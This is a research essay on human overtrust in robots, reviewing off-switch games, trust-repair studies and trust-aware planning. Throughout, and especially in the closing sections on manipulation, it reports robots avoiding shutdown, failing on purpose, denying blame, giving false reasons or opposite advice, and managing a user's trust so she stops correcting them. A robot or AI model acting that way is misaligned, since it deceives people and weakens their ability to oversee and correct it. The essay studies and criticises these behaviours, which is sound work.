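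Even a perfectly rational person may lack information. The woman might approve tea because she believes the robot has checked and found no coffee. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when a person has limited information, an AI system helping them sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown, even if the person is perfectly rational. Letting the two communicate never lowers the best result they can achieve together. But limited communication can make the AI system defer less, so a robot that explains itself a little is not always easier to stop.

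*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice between acting and asking to many steps, with the off-switch game as a special case. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds the kind of ignorance that matters most for overtrust. Only the person knows what she wants, and only the AI system knows how good its proposals are. The AI system chooses whether to act or ask, and the person chooses whether to trust or oversee it. If she overestimates the quality of its proposals, she will trust it too often, and it will learn less about what she wants.

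### Estimating how often a user objects

Modeling the user's overtrust would correct the robot's confidence but wouldn't tell it what she wants. If the robot accounted for the woman stopping only 40% of wrong actions, it would calculate 71% instead of 94% and be less sure about tomorrow's drink. If she stopped none, it would ignore her silence and stay at 60%. Even with the corrected 71% estimate, it will still serve the wrong drink in 24% of tasks unless it finds out what she wants in some other way.

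The stopping rate is also hard to estimate, because a contented user and an overtrusting one can behave identically. Suppose the woman stops the robot in 16 of 100 tasks. The robot may be right 60% of the time while she stops 40% of its errors, which leaves her with 24 wrong drinks. Or it may be right 82% of the time while she stops 90% of its errors, which leaves her with about two. The robot can't determine which case it is in by counting objections, no matter how many tasks it observes.

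The robot needs independent evidence of whether its unchallenged actions were right. It could ask "Was that what you wanted?" after a random sample of tasks, although this would miss cases in which the person had already stopped using their own judgement.

The robot could also measure overtrust by making deliberate mistakes and counting how many she stops. Wang and colleagues suggest occasional harmless mistakes for a different purpose, to discourage people from correcting a good robot unnecessarily. But estimating a stopping rate of about 40% to within ten percentage points would take roughly 90 deliberate mistakes. After that many wrong drinks, she would probably trust the robot much less, so the estimate would be out of date.

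A single rate would not be enough anyway, because people miss smooth errors more easily than clumsy ones and may check less as a robot's successes accumulate. A robot that estimated *s* from its clumsy errors in the first week would overestimate *s* for smooth errors a month later. Planners that track a user's trust could follow some of this change, but they would have to infer trust from much the same behaviour that the robot uses to estimate *s*.

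The robot can avoid part of the problem by asking "What would you like to drink?" before it suggests anything, so she doesn't have to catch an error. "I'm making tea, all right?" invites approval, and its value depends on her willingness to object. Asking the open question every morning would be tiresome, and her answer could still be ambiguous, but the robot would not have to interpret silence.

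## Apologies, explanations and robots that track trust

Asking open questions doesn't change how much people trust a robot, but researchers have tried to change trust directly. Some study trust repair, in which a robot apologises, promises to do better or explains itself after an error. Others build robots that estimate a user's trust and take it into account when planning.

Whether such a remedy helps depends on how often people follow the robot when it is right and how often they follow it when it is wrong. Suppose people follow 70% of its good directions and 50% of its bad ones. If an apology raises these rates to 90% and 70%, people trust the robot more but are no better at telling good directions from bad. Most experiments on trust repair measure only one of these rates, or only a questionnaire rating.

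### Apologies and promises during an evacuation

*Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015) reported an online test with 319 participants. A robot led them through a virtual office to a meeting room, either directly or by a detour through another room. Then a fire alarm went off, and they had 30 seconds to get out. The robot guided them towards an unmarked exit, while a sign showed another exit about as far away. When the robot gave no message, 71% of people followed it after the direct route and 24% after the detour.

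Some of the robots that took the detour used a speech bubble straight after arriving to apologise for taking so long or to promise to be a better guide next time. Neither message reliably made people more likely to follow them. Other robots waited until the alarm, then apologised, promised to be a better guide "this time", or displayed "This exit is closer." With each of these messages, people followed the robot about as often as they followed one that had made no mistake. An empty speech bubble had no clear effect, so the words seem to have mattered.

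Robinette and colleagues suggest that a promise about "next time" is weak because there may never be a next time. The evidence that timing matters is stronger for promises than for apologies, since the difference between early and late apologies could be due to chance.

The late messages may also look more persuasive than they were. The researchers excluded people who could not identify the robot's message afterwards. Before this check, the study had 450 participants, about 56 per group. The published statistics imply that the two groups without a speech bubble kept 56 and 58 people, while the five groups with a written message kept only 25 to 41. People who ran straight for the marked exit might never have read the speech bubble, and excluding them would raise the share who followed the robot.

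If the effect of the late apology is real, it made people's judgement worse. The 47-point gap between the two silent robots shows that people were using a robot's record to decide whether to follow it. The apology closed most of that gap, although the robot had done nothing to show it had improved. Its claim to know a closer exit was unfounded, and Robinette and colleagues note that participants did not try to check the claim.

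Nobody was harmed by following the robot, because its exit was real. Refusing was nearly as safe, since only 5 of the 149 people who did not follow failed to get out. But the same words would presumably have persuaded people just as well if the robot had been leading them to a locked door.

### Reasons that contain no information

Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, tested which reasons persuade people to follow a robot. They used the simulated office, where a crowd runs one way and a robot that has already got lost points the other way. About 60 people saw each of the four messages. The figure for no message comes from the group's earlier experiment.

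| The robot's message | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Would you like to follow me? | 22% |
| … because I am a robot? | 25% |
| … because I am an emergency robot? | 32% |
| … because I know the closest exit? | 44% |

"Because I am a robot" is a placebic explanation, which has the form of a reason but contains no useful information. The increase from 12% to 25% could be due to chance. The last two messages worked reliably better than no message. However, the most persuasive reason was misleading, because the robot's exit was no closer than the crowd's.

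More detail did not persuade more people. In a second experiment, a long message claimed that the robot knew where the emergency was and could use its camera to find an unblocked exit. It persuaded 39% of people, compared with 42% for the short claim about the closest exit, and people who received it took 7.5 seconds longer to leave. Nayyar and colleagues warn that explanations can influence people regardless of content and may lead them to trust robots too much.

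These effects may be smaller when the robot is physically present, because almost everyone in the smoke-alarm test by Nayyar and colleagues followed the robot, so no message could have increased that number by much.

A message helps a person judge a robot only if the robot is more likely to give it when it is right than when it is wrong, or the reverse. By Bayes' rule:

odds that the robot is right after the message = odds before × (chance of the message if right / chance of the message if wrong)

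If a robot always says "I know the closest exit", the fraction is 1 and the odds should not change. But suppose, for illustration, that the kitchen robot guesses the right drink 60% of the time, and says "I'm not sure" before 70% of its wrong guesses and 10% of its right ones. When it says it isn't sure, the chance that it is right falls to 18%. When it doesn't, the chance rises to 82%. The woman can then save her attention for the mornings when the robot says it is unsure.

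### Robots that acknowledge their failures

A robot that recognises its own failures could give this kind of useful message. The tangram experiment by Tabatabaei and colleagues tested how people respond when a robot does this. In three of the six puzzles, the robot froze, misplaced a piece or failed to grip one. The failure was the same each time for 18 people and different each time for the other 36.

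The researchers also varied how the robot responded to each failure. Once, it carried on as if nothing had happened. Once, it apologised, said something might have gone wrong and asked the person to make any necessary fixes. Once, it named the error, apologised and then corrected anything that needed correcting.

Average trust fell from 6.66 out of 7 before any failure to 5.69 after the first one. Whether the failures were all alike made no reliable difference to trust, although after two failures, people rated the robot as less intelligent if the failures were different than if they were the same. After a misplaced piece or a failed grip, people trusted the robot more if it acknowledged the error at all, and the vague message worked about as well as the full one. After freezing, acknowledging the error made no reliable difference.

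Some of this extra trust is deserved, because a robot that notices and fixes its errors is more useful than one that doesn't. The vague message may also help people correct the robot. When the robot stayed silent, one participant felt "very lost and unsure whether to help or not", and a request for help removes that doubt. But the researchers measured trust only through ratings, so the results don't show whether people then relied on the robot more or checked it more carefully. The robot also never raised a false alarm, so the experiment could not test whether people learn how reliable its warnings are.

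A robot that admits some of its errors can create a new kind of overtrust. Its user may come to treat its silence as a sign that it has made no error, much as a robot can treat a user's silence as approval. In the kitchen example, the robot would still be wrong on 18% of the mornings when it gave no warning. If the woman assumed that it always knew when it was wrong, she would stop checking whenever it gave no warning.

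Mistakes about a person's goal are the errors a robot is least likely to notice. It can detect an empty gripper with a sensor, but if it wrongly infers that someone wants tea, it will count making the tea as a success and have no error to report until the person objects.

### Sad faces and second chances

Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, tested an apology from a four-legged robot with a face on a small screen. The robot worked with 30 students on two tasks modelled on building work, fetching foam blocks for a wall and counting the bricks left in storage. In each task it succeeded once and showed a happy face, then failed, showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

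In the delivery task, trust on a scale from 0 to 100 fell from 76.5 after the success to 57.0 after the failure, then rose to 65.6 after the apology. The apology seemed to recover 44% of the lost trust in this task and 38% in the counting task. But every participant received the apology, so some of the recovery may have come from the passage of time or from answering the same questions again.

The apology raised ratings of the robot's warmth above their initial level after the delivery failure, but only partly restored ratings of its competence. This is fairly sensible, because an apology is some evidence that the robot is polite but almost no evidence that it can count bricks correctly.

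After one failure, 90% of people said they would give the robot another similar task, but after two only 63% did. Those who refused often pointed out that it had made two errors in two simple tasks. Those who agreed said that the apology and the admission justified one more try, so the apology influenced some decisions. Willingness to assign another task is closer to reliance than a trust rating is, but people were only saying what they would do, and a wrong delivery of foam blocks does little harm.

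Naderi and colleagues propose that after two errors in a row, a robot should show evidence for its work, ask a person to confirm before it continues, or switch to a safer method. A photograph of the bricks would be more useful than an apology because a worker could use it to check the count. Asking for confirmation helps only if the person is willing to say no.

Two errors in a row is a weak trigger, though, because a robot that independently gets one task in five wrong would take 30 tasks on average to reach it, and would make about six errors in that time. The robot would also have to detect its errors, and it doesn't record the tea as one if nobody objects.

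In *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023), 400 people worked in a virtual warehouse with a robot that, for most of them, picked three wrong boxes out of ten. Apologies and denials restored more trust among people who saw the robot as capable of conscious experience, although that belief doesn't help anyone predict whether the robot will pick the right box. Esterwood and Robert warn that effective trust repair by a robot that can't do better will lead people to trust it when they shouldn't.

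### A remedy that reduced both kinds of error

The best evidence that a remedy can improve people's judgement comes from a study of a software assistant. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), members of the public answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients. Participants gave their own answer, saw the assistant's, made a final choice and then learned the correct answer. They rated their trust in the assistant after each of the 30 problems.

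Doctors accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. But when their trust was low, they also rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore had the assistant give reasons for its answer when trust was low, and reasons why its answer might be wrong when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance, which includes both accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice, by up to 38%. Forcing people to pause when their trust was high also made them accept less wrong advice.

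Something similar might work for a robot. If the woman has accepted every drink for a month, the robot could say, "I'm making tea because the milk is out, but you take milk in coffee too." This gives her a reason to think about what she wants. But the assistant relied on people reporting their trust after every problem. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from behaviour alone, they could not reliably identify when it was very high or very low.

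### A robot that plans around trust

Some robots estimate a person's trust from their behaviour. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) describes one that clears a table holding three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. When the robot reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or step in and move the object themselves. If the robot succeeds, the team earns 1 point for a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. If it fails, the team loses nothing for a bottle, 4 points for the can and 9 for the glass. If the person steps in, the team scores 0.

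The robot can't observe trust, so it treats it as a hidden number, *T*, from 1 to 7. After each action, it expects trust to change according to a simple rule:

*T*(next) = *a* × *T*(now) + *d* + random variation

The values of *a* and *d* depend on what happened, such as a success with a bottle or a failure with the glass. Chen and colleagues estimated them from the trust ratings that 222 people gave after each step of an online version of the task. Trust rose after successes and fell after failures, and it fell further when it had been high.

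The model then connects trust to behaviour. The more someone trusts the robot, the lower their estimate of *p*, the chance that it will fail. For the wine glass, they expect to gain *V* points by letting the robot continue:

*V* = 3 × (1 − *p*) − 9 × *p*

The chance that they let it continue is 1 / (1 + e^(−*V*)). Someone who puts *p* at 0.1 lets the robot take the glass 86% of the time, while someone who puts it at 0.4 does so only 14% of the time. The robot can therefore infer a person's trust from what they do. It raises its estimate if they let it pick up something risky and lowers it if they step in. It then chooses the sequence of actions with the highest expected score, accounting for how each action will change the person's trust and how that trust will affect what they do next.

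A model that included trust predicted people's choices only slightly better than one that ignored it, even though it had more adjustable parameters. Planning with the trust model still changed the robot's behavior. The robot moved the bottles first and left the glass until last, after people had seen it succeed several times. A comparison robot that ignored trust started with the glass because it was worth the most.

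In tests with 201 people online and 20 people beside a real robot, the trust-planning robot earned significantly more points. People stepped in to save the glass 31% less often online and 71% less often in the laboratory. But the robot never failed in these tests, so every intervention was unnecessary, and any method that discouraged intervention would have improved the score. Moving plastic bottles is also weak evidence that a robot can handle a wine glass, so the same sequence could lead people to trust a robot that was about to break the glass.

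### Why an unreliable robot should not maximise trust

More trust improves the score only if the robot is reliable enough. If *p* is now the robot's true chance of failing, letting it take the glass is worth 3 − 12*p* points on average, which is positive only when *p* is below one in four. A robot that fails nine times in ten loses an average of 7.8 points each time a person lets it try. It would lose an average of 6.7 points per attempt with the highly trusting person above and 1.1 with the doubtful one.

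Chen and colleagues simulated such a robot that could fail on purpose. They also lowered the reward for moving a bottle to 0.3, so the robot lost less by dropping one. The robot that planned for the best score first reached for the can to test the person's trust. If the simulated person let it continue, it estimated that trust was high and deliberately failed with the bottles, so that the person would step in when it reached for the glass. If the person stopped it at the can, trust was already low and it had no need to fail on purpose.

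A robot programmed to maximise trust started with the glass instead, because people were most likely to step in at the beginning, and if they did, they would not see the robot fail. Its average score was −1.65, against −1.36 for the robot programmed to maximise points. Chen and colleagues conclude that maximising trust can hurt performance when a robot is unreliable.

The difference is only 0.29 points, about a tenth of what the team earns when the robot moves the glass safely. The researchers did not test deliberate failure on people, and it might not work on them as the model predicts. The model represents trust as one number, so a dropped bottle lowers trust in everything the robot does, but a real person might conclude only that the robot has a weak grip. If the kitchen robot dropped a spoon to make the woman more watchful, she might watch its gripper and still not question its choice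 of drink.

A robot that can talk could tell users that it often drops glasses, but Chen and colleagues' robot arm could not speak, which is partly why they considered failure as a signal. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends reducing overtrust by revealing the conditions under which a robot may fail, and proposes letting users experience its limits in first sessions before they use it unsupervised. The cat-feeding experiment suggests one such session won't be enough, since the effect of an early warning on trust had mostly faded after a week of successes.

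### Choosing words to keep trust high

*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) shows the problem with maximising trust more clearly. In each of 60 online rounds, participants either sent a hospital robot to deliver medicine by itself or drove it by remote control. The robot succeeded 75% of the time when it worked alone. When it failed, it gave a short explanation, a long explanation, an apology with a promise, or a denial that blamed something else.

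In this model, the hidden trust state is either high or low. People in the high state sent the robot alone on every simple delivery and 91% of complex ones, while people in the low state did so about half the time. The table gives the estimated chance of each state after the robot makes a delivery alone.

| What happened | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 100% | 21% |
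| Failure, then a denial | 88% | 0% |
| Failure, then a short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Failure, then a long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Failure, then an apology and a promise | 67% | 4% |

Suppose the robot estimates a 50% chance that a person's trust is high, and the person sends it on a complex delivery. Because trusting people do this more often, the estimate rises to 66%. If the delivery fails, the estimate falls to 58% when the robot denies responsibility and to 46% when it apologises. A robot designed only to maximise trust after a failure would deny responsibility whenever it estimated the chance of high trust at above about 42%, and give a long explanation otherwise.

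The estimates are rough because they come from only 16 people. Every failure came with a message, so they also can't show whether any message works better than saying nothing. But keeping trust high was a bad aim under the study's scoring. Participants earned 50 points when the robot delivered successfully alone, lost 100 when it failed, and earned 30 by driving it themselves. Sending it alone therefore earned 12.5 points on average, less than half of what driving earned. The robot would have needed to succeed about 87% of the time for sending it alone to be the better choice. Some people may reasonably have preferred to avoid the time and effort of driving, but for anyone trying to maximise their score, as the instructions asked, a denial that preserved high trust encouraged the worse choice.

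Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denials that shift blame from a robot that was at fault. The long explanations raise a similar problem. One was that a staff member had cleaned the camera lens, "so this won't happen again", although the chance of failure stayed the same throughout the experiment.

### Whether such robots would manipulate people

A robot that can predict how its actions will change someone's trust can also use that prediction against them. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) simulates a robot that scouts buildings and advises a person whether to put on heavy protective gear. The simulation assumes that someone who distrusts the robot tends to do the opposite of what it recommends, so the robot's best plan was to give such a person the opposite of its real advice. *ToP-ToM* (Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi, 2023) found the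 same behaviour in a simulated card game when the robot's only reward was for the team's performance.

These results depend on the assumption that distrustful people do the opposite of what they are told. If they ignore the robot instead, false advice does not help it reach its goal. But nobody programmed either robot to deceive. The deception followed from each robot's goal and its model of the person, so a designer might not notice it.

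Both groups responded by adding a reward for trust, which seems to bring back the problem of maximising trust. This is fairly safe in Guo, Shi and Yang's simulation, because trust rises only when the robot's advice turns out to be right. But a real robot could also get the reward with a well-timed apology or a false denial.

A spoken warning looks like a better way to lower excessive trust than the faked failure used by Chen and colleagues' simulated robot. Some of this influence may be justified, since the person saves the glass as a result, and a parent might similarly let a child lose a game to teach caution. But the gain in the simulation is small, and the person comes away with the false belief that the robot drops bottles. If they discover the trick, they will no longer know what any of its failures mean.

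Requiring robots to be truthful would not remove the problem. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that selective disclosure can change people's decisions even when every stated fact is true. For example, a robot could say that it has made breakfast successfully thirty times without mentioning that it made the same breakfast each time.

The objection is most serious when the robot is wrong about what the person wants. Chen and colleagues' robot knew the value of every object on the table, so it could tell when an intervention would help. A kitchen robot that is wrongly confident the woman wants tea would count her stepping in as a loss. It might do a few easy jobs first, as the table-clearing robot did with the bottles, to make her less likely to stop it from reaching for the tea tin. It could do this without lying or intending harm, and the better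 it managed her trust, the less likely she would be to correct it.

Designers could reduce this danger by keeping trust out of the robot's goal and not letting it choose actions for their effect on trust. The robot could still use its trust estimate to decide when to show evidence against its own guess, as Srinivasan and Thomason's assistant did. If the estimate were wrong, the woman would hear an unnecessary reason to doubt the tea, which is much less harmful than losing her chance to object.
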